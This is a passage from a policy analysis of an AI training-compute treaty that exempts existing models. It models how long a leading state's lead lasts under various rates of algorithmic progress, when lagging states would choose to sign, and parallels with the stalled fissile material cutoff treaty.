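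If State A also improves its model by the equivalent of h times as much training computation each year, the new model has to catch up with a moving target. The condition becomes g^t = R × h^t, and the time is

t = ln R / (ln g − ln h).

With h = 1.5, State A's lead lasts ln 50 / ln 2, or about 5.6 years, and State B's lasts 3.3 years. If post-training improves an old model as fast as better methods improve new ones, new models never catch up.

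The estimate runs from the date State A finishes its model, not the date the treaty takes effect, because methods keep improving in between. If State A finished its present model at the end of 2027, then with g = 3 and no further post-training, a new model at the threshold could match it in mid-2031, only half a year after the treaty enters into force. If a cutoff at signature lets State A keep a successor that it rushes to finish in July 2029 with 1.5×10^27 FLOP, R is 150 and the successor stays ahead until about January 2034. State A gains one year from the extra computation and a year and a half from training with the methods of 2029.

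Without a treaty, lagging developers can also increase their computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. A developer that starts at 10^25 FLOP and grows at that rate, while methods improve threefold a year, would match State A's present model in about 1.6 years, but State A would have a better model by then. Under the treaty, State A can improve its present model only through post-training, but State C takes more than twice as long to reach it.

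### When the treaty also stops research

If the MIRI draft's ban on research into more efficient training works completely, g is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the formula has no solution and new models never match the existing ones. State A stays at fifty times the threshold and State B at ten times until they retire their models.

A ban that works only partly has nearly the same effect. If efficiency still improves by 20 per cent a year, State C needs over 21 years to match State A's model. At 10 per cent it needs 41 years, far longer than a treaty is likely to stay unchanged. The lead could also grow if State A's agents continued the research in secret while State C obeyed the ban.

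Regulators can cause the same freeze without banning any research by lowering the threshold as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year and regulators cut the threshold to a third each year, the best new model never improves. That is the safety purpose of the adjustment, but if existing models remain exempt, each cut also prevents State C from catching up.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead by training larger models. But it would keep the lead its existing models gave it when the treaty took effect, and the research ban would protect that lead from newcomers. How much this matters depends on how large the lead is at that point and whether the lagging states already have good models.

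### How fast training becomes more efficient

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or 2.83-fold a year. Several later estimates are similar. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year from two families of open-weight models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold and a threefold estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). However, this last estimate measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them, because it is based on the falling price of answers from open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

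Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the training gains came from. They undid one improvement at a time in a small language model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Combined, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as in an LSTM, an older type of network, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test still left the total below 100, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had found for the whole period.

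The missing gains seem to appear only in larger models. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. They extrapolate that, for a model trained with 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the combined gain from all improvements since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. That amount of compute fits the trend for notable models in 2023 but is far below that year's largest runs. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the gain comes from switching to transformers and from balancing model size and training data better. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

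These results are extrapolated from much smaller models, the largest transformer having only 29 million weights, and they do not cover reinforcement learning or anything else developed after 2023. But they change how negotiators should read the formula, because a method's efficiency gain can grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. To match State A's model while training at the threshold, developers need methods that together improve efficiency 50-fold at State A's scale of 5×10^26 FLOP, and they may not be able to identify those methods from small experiments.

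A past average is also a weak basis for predicting future gains over a model that already uses modern methods. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Nobody has measured g as the yearly improvement over the leader's current methods at a fixed scale, which is the form a treaty needs.

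A training cap may itself reduce g, even if research stays legal. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computation, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need large runs both to discover some gains and to benefit from them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* predicts that if computation grows half as fast, the length of tasks AI can handle will also grow half as fast. Still, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP allows experiments far larger than those used to test many of today's methods, so progress would probably slow rather than stop.

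Other work suggests much faster progress. Epoch AI concludes that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the most efficient models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall a year, including gains from post-training.

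The table gives the catch-up time in years for each of these rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | State B's model | State A's model | State A's model, improved 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (research stops) | Never | Never | Never |
| 1.3 (Gundlach and colleagues, very small models) | 8.8 | 14.9 | Never |
| 2.1 (Gundlach and colleagues, at 1.3×10^22 FLOP) | 3.1 | 5.3 | 11.6 |
| 2.83 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
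| 3.5 (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 10 (Epoch AI's "possibly") | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 16 (MIRI, low) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 60 (MIRI, high) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

MIRI's rates are so high partly because they describe how quickly developers reach a level that others have already reached. Such developers know that the level is achievable, can read about some of the methods and can train on answers from better models. State C would be in this position if State A sold access to its model. Without that access, and with research still legal, three to five years seems a more reasonable guess for how long State A's model would stay ahead, though AI-assisted research could shorten that. If efficiency used to grow threefold a year and now grows two to three times as fast in Cotra's sense, the new rate is 9- to 27-fold a year, and others would match State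 A's old model within two years.

State A might well be the first to match its exempt model with one trained below the threshold, because its researchers would have the best AI to help them. If its methods improved ninefold a year while State C's improved threefold, State A could replace its exempt model with a better one below the threshold after 1.8 years. State C would still be a factor of seven behind, and the gap would keep widening for as long as State A kept its methods secret. The catch-up formula gives the time State C needs to match a particular old model, but State A may have a better model by then.

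Fast progress in post-training can also prolong the lead, because some of the new techniques work on old weights. Suppose efficiency improves 16-fold a year, and State A can use some of the new techniques to improve its old model fivefold a year. New models then gain only 3.2-fold a year on the old one, and State A stays ahead for 3.4 years instead of 1.4. A high estimate of g is therefore reassuring only if the treaty limits post-training or if most of the gains require training a new model from scratch.

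### What training computation leaves out

Two models with the same effective training computation can differ in usefulness. State A could give its model more time to compute each answer. If State C has fewer chips, it will get less power from a model of the same quality.

State C's new model, with 300 billion weights, takes about a seventh as much computation per token as State A's model with two trillion, if both use all their weights. For routine work, State C may prefer seven copies of a slightly weaker model to one copy of the best, so it could catch up commercially before its model is as capable as State A's. Extra copies may not help with some other tasks, such as finding a serious software flaw that only the strongest model can detect.

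Gundlach and colleagues mention other improvements that a FLOP count misses. Some make training more stable, so that fewer runs fail. Others save time and electricity without reducing the number of operations, or teach a model to follow instructions. These improvements may help a newcomer more than the leader, whose engineers have already solved many of the problems involved. Developers can also hire experienced staff from one another, and no formula based on computation accounts for this.

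### Open-weight models and distillation

In today's market, followers stay much closer to the leaders than one might expect from the formula. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far an open-weight model lags behind the first public closed model to reach its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release.

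Other measurements mostly agree. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from METR's data on task lengths, with closed models able to handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports a gap that varies over time, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The choice of test also matters. SemiAnalysis found V3 almost equal to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released only seven months earlier.

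The true gap may be wider than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open-weight developers may be tuning their models to the public tests. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a given score with unreleased models before they release anything. A treaty that registered unreleased models would also protect this hidden part of the lead.

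These figures do not mean that State C would catch up within a few months under a treaty. If training budgets grow 4.1-fold and efficiency threefold a year, a three-month lag corresponds to less than a twofold difference in effective computation, while the gap between State A's model and the threshold is 50-fold. Open-weight developers have also kept up partly by training ever larger models, which the treaty would forbid.

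Open-weight models would weaken the lock-in mainly because they would be exempt too. If State B publishes its 10^26 FLOP model before the cutoff, State C can download it and is then only a factor of five behind State A. If the best open-weight model at the cutoff is as close to the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro is now, the exemption preserves a much smaller lead over any state with enough chips to run that model, though a research ban would make even this lead permanent. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States, while developers outside the two countries were probably a couple of years behind. States other than the United States and China would therefore benefit most from downloading a model, but they would have to trust weights trained by a foreign developer.

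Distillation also helps followers, because training on a better model's answers gives them some of the benefit of a large training run without doing one. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would cost only $80,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. State A's model would need only about 3×10^22 FLOP to generate them, so State C could stay below the threshold even if the treaty counted this computation as part of State C's training.

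A small model trained on a larger one's answers usually does best on tasks that resemble the examples, and may lack the larger model's breadth. Distillation alone also does little to help State C overtake State A. To protect its lead, State A could hide its model's reasoning or refuse to sell to State C at all, but it would lose revenue. It could not restrict State B's open-weight model in these ways, and State C could run that model on its own chips to produce as much training data as it could afford.

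## How a lagging state weighs signing against catching up

A lagging state that signs a treaty exempting models trained before a cutoff date gives up the chance to match the leader by training larger models. How much it gives up depends on how likely it was to match the leader without the treaty. Its estimate of that likelihood also determines which cutoff date it prefers.

### Which lagging states want a late date

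A late cutoff date gives State B more time to train larger models, but State A gets the same extra time. State A's largest run is now five times State B's. Suppose State A's largest run grows fourfold a year, about the recent average for notable models, and State B's grows b-fold. After a delay of t years, the ratio between them is

5 × (4/b)^t.

| Yearly growth of State B's largest run | No delay | One year | Two years | Three years |
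|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 5 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Fourfold | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sixfold | 5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

At sixfold growth, State B should ask for a late cutoff date, since it would catch up in about four years. At threefold growth, every year of delay leaves it further behind, so it should want the list of existing models closed as early as possible, even though this locks in a fivefold gap.

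State C usually loses from delay. After a year, State A's best model would have used 200 times the threshold amount of training compute instead of 50 times. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer limited to the threshold would need 4.8 years to match that model, instead of 3.6. State C could use the extra year to train a small exempt model of its own, but that would do little to close the gap with State A.

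Real training runs are too irregular to follow such smooth curves. Suppose State B finishes a model of 4×10^26 FLOP in March 2029, and State A rushes to finish the successor to its own largest model, at 1.5×10^27 FLOP, at the start of July. State A's largest grandfathered model would have 5 times the training compute of State B's under a February cutoff, 1.25 times under an April cutoff and 3.75 times under a cutoff at the end of July. State B would therefore press for April. Governments will probably argue for a cutoff just after their own developers' next big run.

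It is hard to tell which row of the table describes China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. Yet Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much computing power for AI. Chinese developers may have kept up through better methods, distillation or tuning to public tests, none of which requires their training runs to grow faster than American ones. A government in that position might do well in an unrestricted race but still prefer an early date for a limit based on computation.

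### The signing calculation

Suppose State B's government weighs its chance of reaching parity with State A within ten years against the danger of an AI catastrophe and the penalties for staying out of the treaty. Let V be the value of parity to State B, q₀ its chance of parity without the treaty and q₁ its chance under the treaty. Let D be the value of the danger that the treaty removes, and P the cost of the penalties. State B signs if

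D + P > (q₀ − q₁) × V.

If parity is worth 100 to State B (V = 100) and signing cuts its chance of parity from 0.4 to 0.1, the lower chance is an expected loss of 30. If signing also brings benefits of 15 from the avoided danger and 10 from avoided penalties, the total of 25 is less than the loss, so State B refuses. If a sunset on State A's exemption raises the chance of parity under the treaty to 0.2, the loss falls to 20 and State B signs.

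| Case | q₀ | q₁ | V | Loss from signing | Decision if D + P = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright exemption | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | Refuse |
| Exemption with a sunset | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | Sign |
| Exemption with a complete ban on AI research | 0.4 | 0 | 100 | 40 | Refuse |
| Outright exemption, when chip controls already hold State B back | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | Sign |
| Sunset, when parity matters twice as much | 0.4 | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | Refuse |

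The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a safety measure can lead a state not to sign. A complete ban on research into better training methods makes the treaty safer but removes State B's last way to catch up. To make up for that loss, the ban would have to raise the value of the avoided danger by at least 15 in this example.

State B's view of the danger could easily outweigh everything else. Suppose it considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as parity is good, a loss of 1,000. The avoided danger is then worth 15 if the treaty lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points. Amodei has put the chance of things going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. If State B's leaders believed even the lower figure and thought the treaty would halve it, the avoided danger would be worth 50 and they would sign without a sunset. A leading state may therefore do more to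 persuade a lagging one by sharing evidence of danger than by adjusting the cutoff date, provided the lagging state trusts the evidence.

State B's choice also depends on what happens if it refuses. State A would be foolish to accept the treaty without State B, because State B could then train past State A's frozen model in about eleven months at sixfold growth. The treaty, and the whole reduction in danger it would bring, therefore depends on State B signing. But without a treaty, there would be no group of member states to punish State B for staying out. Any penalty would have to come from State A alone, perhaps through export controls on chips.

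State C is in the opposite position. The others can go ahead without it, so it gets most of the added safety whether it signs or not. Its chance of parity is already small. If signing lowers that chance from 0.05 to 0.02, it loses 3 on the same scale, so a modest penalty for not signing is enough to persuade it to sign.

When State B refuses to sign because of a shortfall of 5, both sides usually lose. If parity is zero-sum, State A gains the 30 that State B gives up by signing, and it also faces less danger. State A could return part of that gain and still come out ahead. The original terms fail because they give State A nearly all the benefit, so better terms could save the treaty if State B believed State A would keep to them.

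### The inputs nobody knows

In the first row of the table, State B refuses if its chance of parity without a treaty is above 0.35 and signs if it is below. Forecasters cannot distinguish a 0.3 chance from a 0.4 chance when the outcome depends on chip factories, export controls and research methods several years ahead. State B knows its own plans better than State A does, but it has a reason to exaggerate them, because a state that seems certain to catch up can demand better terms, and State A has a reason to dismiss even an honest forecast.

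The chance of parity under the treaty is just as uncertain. It depends on how much State A may improve its old model through post-training and on how fast training becomes more efficient. Estimates of that rate differ widely.

People also disagree about what parity is worth. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports a Chinese academic's warning that failure could bring a decline in national power and even shift the balance over Taiwan. If that is right, almost no penalty will persuade Beijing to give up a real chance of parity. But if a country can get most of the benefits from a model a few months or years behind the best, parity matters much less. Parity may also be worth more to generals than to economic planners, so a state's estimate of its value may depend on who makes it.

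State A might not impose the penalties, because cutting off trade hurts its own companies too. State B may also expect State A to lift any penalties within a few years.

These gaps make the formula a poor way to predict whether a particular government will sign. It is more useful for helping negotiators check which term a proposed concession would change and by how much.

### When the leader can rewrite the terms

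So far, State B has assumed that State A will keep its promises. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why a state might doubt this. Two states can fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both, because the one that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to demand more. The problem is especially serious when they are bargaining over a source of power. In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Soviet Union invaded that winter. The Finnish government probably feared that giving up the islands would make the next Soviet demand harder to resist.

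In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that several apparently different explanations of war involve the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight now, because the other side cannot promise to be as generous later as it can be today.

This applies to an AI treaty even if nobody goes to war. A model with fifty times the threshold is a source of power, and the treaty would let State A keep one while State B stopped trying to build its own. State A could use the model to improve its weapons, break into computer systems or strengthen its economy. Five years later, State A might ask to postpone the sunset or loosen the cap on post-training, and State B would be less able to refuse.

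A small doubt about State A's promises can be decisive. Take the treaty with a sunset, under which State B loses 20 and gains 25. Let r be the probability that State A refuses to retire its model on the agreed date. In that case State B's chance of parity falls back to 0.1, which costs it another 10. Suppose State A also uses its advantage to extract concessions worth 30. State B now signs only if

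20 + 40r < 25,

so r must be below 12.5 per cent. If State A merely kept its model and demanded nothing more, State B could tolerate a probability of up to 50 per cent.

This argument has limits. State A can exploit its lead without a treaty too, so staying out protects State B only if it expects to catch up. State B can also credibly threaten to leave the treaty and resume training, as long as it keeps its chips and engineers. If both states have nuclear weapons, State A can't simply dictate terms.

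State A also faces a commitment problem, because State B could sign, spend several years improving its methods, and withdraw when it was ready to train a better model. The Washington Naval Treaty ended in a similar way. Japan, which had accepted the smallest share of the three leading navies, gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 and was free of the limits from the end of 1936. The two stronger powers had tried to preserve the treaty.

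### Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown

The closest thing to a test of Chinese opinion came over the weekend of September 12 and 13, 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI. On Monday, September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance, and called instead for the "open and inclusive development" of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

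Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that the next day Guo urged governments to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get out of control. Chinese authorities had just published a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks. But Guo said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. Beijing would presumably object to a treaty designed by Washington and a few American companies, whatever its cutoff date.

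Chinese commentators were more direct about the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst whom Qi interviewed, thought that whoever is struggling to keep a lead wants everyone else to slow down, but he expected no company to slow down in practice. Li Yong, a researcher at the China Association of International Trade, described the warnings about runaway AI as a cover for protecting investors. The Global Times chooses experts who support the government's line, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese scholars think in general and better evidence of how officials want the public to see the proposal.

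This suspicion predates the September appeals. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology (cited in Thorbecke 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Such critics could point to Amodei's essay, which combined a proposed speed limit with tighter controls on chip exports to China. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong called the essay an attempt to cling to "a vanishing market lead" (quoted in Forlini 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

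Chinese thinking about the danger from AI may be changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in mid-November that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and some readers take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

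Two weeks later, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao wanted rules to make AI systems trustworthy but opposed restrictions that would hold back development. *Qiushi*'s warning raises D in the formula, but Gao's remark implies a high V, so the two together don't show that Beijing has moved towards signing.

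*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) offers a more hopeful interpretation. Singer thinks Beijing's rejection probably reflects its rivalry with the United States rather than a permanent position, and may well change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is plausible, since evidence from a Chinese laboratory would be much harder to dismiss as an American tactic. But the change would take time, and the number of existing models would grow in the meantime.

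All these statements respond to calls for a slowdown, and none specifies what China would accept in a treaty with a cutoff date. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Guo's remarks include no such condition, but the prediction is consistent with the complaints about containment. It also implies that an outright exemption combined with an effective research ban would be close to the worst offer Washington could make.

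A threat to hold back China's progress would work by lowering q₀ or raising P. If State B believed its chance of parity without a treaty would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, it would sign even with an outright exemption. But a threat works only if State A will withdraw it once State B signs, and State B may expect State A to use it again in the next dispute. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so Beijing may also think it has already suffered most of the penalty.

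### American fears that a slowdown helps China

Many American politicians expect a slowdown to have the opposite effect. On September 14, Trump wrote that "whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini). Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that a day earlier he had said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge.

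Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of both. In Leavy's view, rules that require developers to stay in control of their models would discourage American companies from publishing weights and leave open-weight models to Chinese companies. Leavy notes that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months.

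Some Americans fear that a slowdown would lose their country's lead, while some Chinese critics fear that it would preserve that lead. They are mostly thinking of different arrangements. China gains if American companies slow down alone, but a treaty that freezes training in both countries and exempts existing models favours the United States. Both groups could be partly right about a treaty that limits large training runs but allows research. The leading state would lose its lead after some years, but could use its model freely until then.

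The companies face the same difficulty. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes it as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Inspections could give both companies that assurance, but they would not satisfy a state that objects to its place in the ranking, because even a perfectly verified freeze would keep it there.

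Some people in Washington haven't ruled out a joint limit. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to define urgent safety concerns together and share research on AI. Trump softened his language in November, saying after he met Xi in Shenzhen that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule applies equally to old and new models and doesn't reduce either side's lead, which probably made it easier to accept than a limit on training.

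### Pakistan and the fissile material cutoff treaty

A proposed treaty would ban states from producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that make nuclear weapons explode. Its structure is almost the same as that of a training ban that exempts existing models. Diplomats have argued for three decades over whether the treaty should also cover material that states have already produced.

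During the Cold War, neither superpower wanted to freeze its stockpile of fissile material at a lower level than its rival's. In December 1993, after the Cold War had ended, the UN General Assembly called by consensus for a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that now has 65 members and decides by consensus, appointed the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find terms for starting talks.

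Shannon found that delegations disagreed about existing stocks. Some wanted to discuss only future production, and others wanted to include past production (Conference on Disarmament, 1995). He responded with a mandate that each side could read in its own way. It referred to a ban on "production", and his report stated that delegations could still raise the question of scope once talks began.

Supporters of a narrow treaty argued, in the summary of the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, that this first step would permanently cap military production in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and bring some inspection to India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also argued that a modest mandate would let negotiations start, and that success would build confidence for further measures. The same argument could be made for an AI treaty that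 leaves existing models for later.

The ambiguity allowed members to agree on a mandate, but no treaty followed. The committee set up in 1995 "never got off the ground", according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material Cut Off Treaty*. In August 1998, three months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the Conference established a new committee on Shannon's terms, which met for a few weeks and lapsed at the end of the session. In May 2009 the members agreed on another programme of work that included treaty talks, but Pakistan then prevented the Conference from carrying it out.

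Pakistan objects mainly because India has more fissile material. Its ambassador, Zamir Akram, told the Conference in June 2014 that Pakistan opposed a treaty covering only future production "without addressing existing stockpiles" (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT*, 2014). Kamran Akhtar, a senior Pakistani disarmament official, said that a ban on future production alone would freeze "the existing asymmetries" (Dawn, *Pakistan wants India's entire nuclear programme under IAEA safeguards*).

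The objection grew stronger in 2008, when the countries that control most nuclear exports lifted their restrictions on trade with India but kept them for Pakistan. India could then import uranium for its power stations, freeing more of its own for weapons. Arms Control Today, an American magazine, reported about two years into the deadlock that Akram cited India's exemption as a reason for refusing to open talks. His complaint resembles Beijing's about chips. A state that already faces discriminatory trade rules is less willing to stop while it is behind.

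Pakistan has also attacked the motives of the treaty's supporters. In a paper on the treaty's contents, it points out that the most eager supporters hold stockpiles far larger than they need and have already stopped production, so they would give up nothing. The *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, from Pakistan's Mission to the UN in Geneva, describes such a ban as one of several "cost free proposals". Lagging states could make the same criticism of State A if it had already moved from training larger models to improving its existing one.

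Other governments answered Pakistan at a meeting in February 2010 (UN Geneva 2010). India said that the Conference was no place for regional and bilateral disputes. Japan sympathised with Pakistan's situation but rejected its claim that the treaty served only to stop the spread of weapons. The Conference's secretary-general, Sergei Ordzhonikidze, could not see how merely adopting a programme of work would harm any country's security. Pakistan evidently disagreed. Once talks had begun on a narrow mandate, it would have faced growing pressure to accept a narrow treaty.

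As an alternative, Pakistan told other governments in 2017 that it would consider a treaty covering existing stocks or past production, according to Pakistan's Press Information Department (2017). Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes Akram's suggestion that the treaty should leave material already in weapons to a later disarmament convention. The treaty would then mainly affect material that a state could still turn into weapons. An AI treaty could similarly let State A run its present model but not train it further or use its unfinished checkpoints.

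It is unclear how far Pakistan's stated reason explains its refusal. In an interview with Akram, Arms Control Today describes Pakistan's position as that it cannot agree to stop until it has closed the gap with India. Yet the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2010 Pakistan had 70 to 90 warheads and India 60 to 80. By 2025 Pakistan had about 170 and India about 180. If the gap is measured in warheads, Pakistan had already closed it when the deadlock began. Arms Control Wonk concludes that Pakistan wants to constrain India without accepting limits on its own stocks, and that, failing this, it has used the time to compete.

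Pakistan can reply that warheads are the wrong measure. India has several tonnes of plutonium from power reactors outside international inspection, some of which it could use in weapons, and its conventional forces are much larger than Pakistan's. Akhtar therefore demanded that inspectors cover India's entire nuclear power programme. State B might likewise insist on counting State A's data centres, chips and engineers as well as its finished models. A treaty that promised parity in exempt models might then not satisfy State B, and negotiators who resolved its stated objection could discover that it had another.

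Supporters have looked for a way around the veto. The General Assembly set up a group of government experts to study the treaty, but Pakistan refused to accept any of the group's conclusions, according to the *Statement by Pakistan at the General Debate of the First Committee* from its UN mission in Geneva. Some governments have considered negotiating outside the Conference, where Pakistan could not block them. But a treaty negotiated that way would not bind Pakistan, one of the three countries that supporters most wanted to inspect.

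Plutonium keeps for thousands of years, so a state that is behind when production stops stays behind. An exempt AI model loses its advantage within a few years if other states may keep improving their methods, which gives State B less reason to hold out than Pakistan has. The deadlock in Geneva has done little harm to the leading nuclear powers, because they already had more material than they needed and most had stopped making it. If State B blocks an AI treaty, by contrast, State A will probably go on training larger models, and State B will have to catch up with a leader that is still advancing.

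## Terms that could make a cutoff acceptable to lagging states

In the signing calculation, State B refuses an outright exemption because it would lose more than it gains, and State C has little reason to sign unless others reward it for signing or penalise it for staying out. State A could change both decisions with concessions. However, lagging states stop training large models as soon as the treaty takes effect, while State A delivers most concessions over the following years, when those states have less to bargain with.

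| Concession | What State B gets | What State C gets | What State A gives up | Effect on safety | Can State A break the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later date or one-time allowance | A chance of parity | Its first model above the threshold | Being the only state with such a large model | More large models, trained with newer methods | Only by withholding chips |
| Payment | Little that it wants | Computing power and services | Money | None, unless it rewards building more clusters | Yes, in the next budget |
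| Sunset on the exemption | Parity on a known date | Fewer states far ahead of it | Its best model | Fewer large models | Yes, by delay or a hidden copy |
| Shared access | Little for its armed forces | Use of a very capable model | Computing capacity and some secrecy | No new model, but more users | Yes, within minutes |
| Jointly run model | A share in a leading model | A share, if it also has a vote | Secrets and its exclusive lead | One more large model under close supervision | Yes, if it hosts the weights |

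### A later date or a one-time allowance

A later cutoff for lagging states would let them train as many models as they could before that date. An allowance for one training run of a stated size is easier to control. If State B may train one model with 5×10^26 FLOP, the same amount as State A's model, it needs 20,000 H100s for about 300 days. Suppose this raises its chance of parity under the treaty from 0.1 to 0.3, which reduces its loss from signing from 30 to 10. Even if the extra model reduced the safety benefit from 15 to 10, State B would still sign, because that benefit plus the 10 it gains by avoiding the penalties for staying out would exceed its loss.

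The naval powers made a similar trade when they let Japan keep the battleship Mutsu and, in exchange, let the United States and Britain complete newer ships. State A might accept such a trade because it would keep its own model.

State B can also rely on this promise more than on the others, because it does the training itself. State A could still refuse to sell it the chips, so State B should ask for delivery before it signs, or for a guaranteed supply. State A may worry that State B will finish the run and then leave the treaty. Inspectors at the site could confirm the size of the run but could not stop State B from leaving.

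### Payment

Money is more likely to persuade State C than State B, whose generals would be very unlikely to give up their chance of parity for any sum that State A's legislature would approve. For State C, $21 million a year would rent 1,200 H100s at two dollars per chip-hour, enough to train a model right at the threshold every hundred days. Providing the same amount of compute to twenty such states would cost about $420 million a year.

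The MIRI draft proposes giving poorer countries technical help and having wealthier members share their costs. Under the draft, the founding members are expected to do much of the early monitoring, when few countries are available to share the work. This matters to small states because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies.

Payment can backfire if it depends on what a country agrees to shut down. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, some refrigerant factories produced more of a waste gas called HFC-23 because carbon markets paid them to destroy it. A fund that paid states to idle large clusters could likewise encourage states to build them. Paying for useful services below the threshold would be safer.

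Later governments may also stop paying. The United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2014, had paid $2 billion by the end of 2024, and cancelled the rest in 2025. State C could ask State A to deposit several years' payments in advance with a bank that State A does not control.

### The Montreal Protocol's delay and fund

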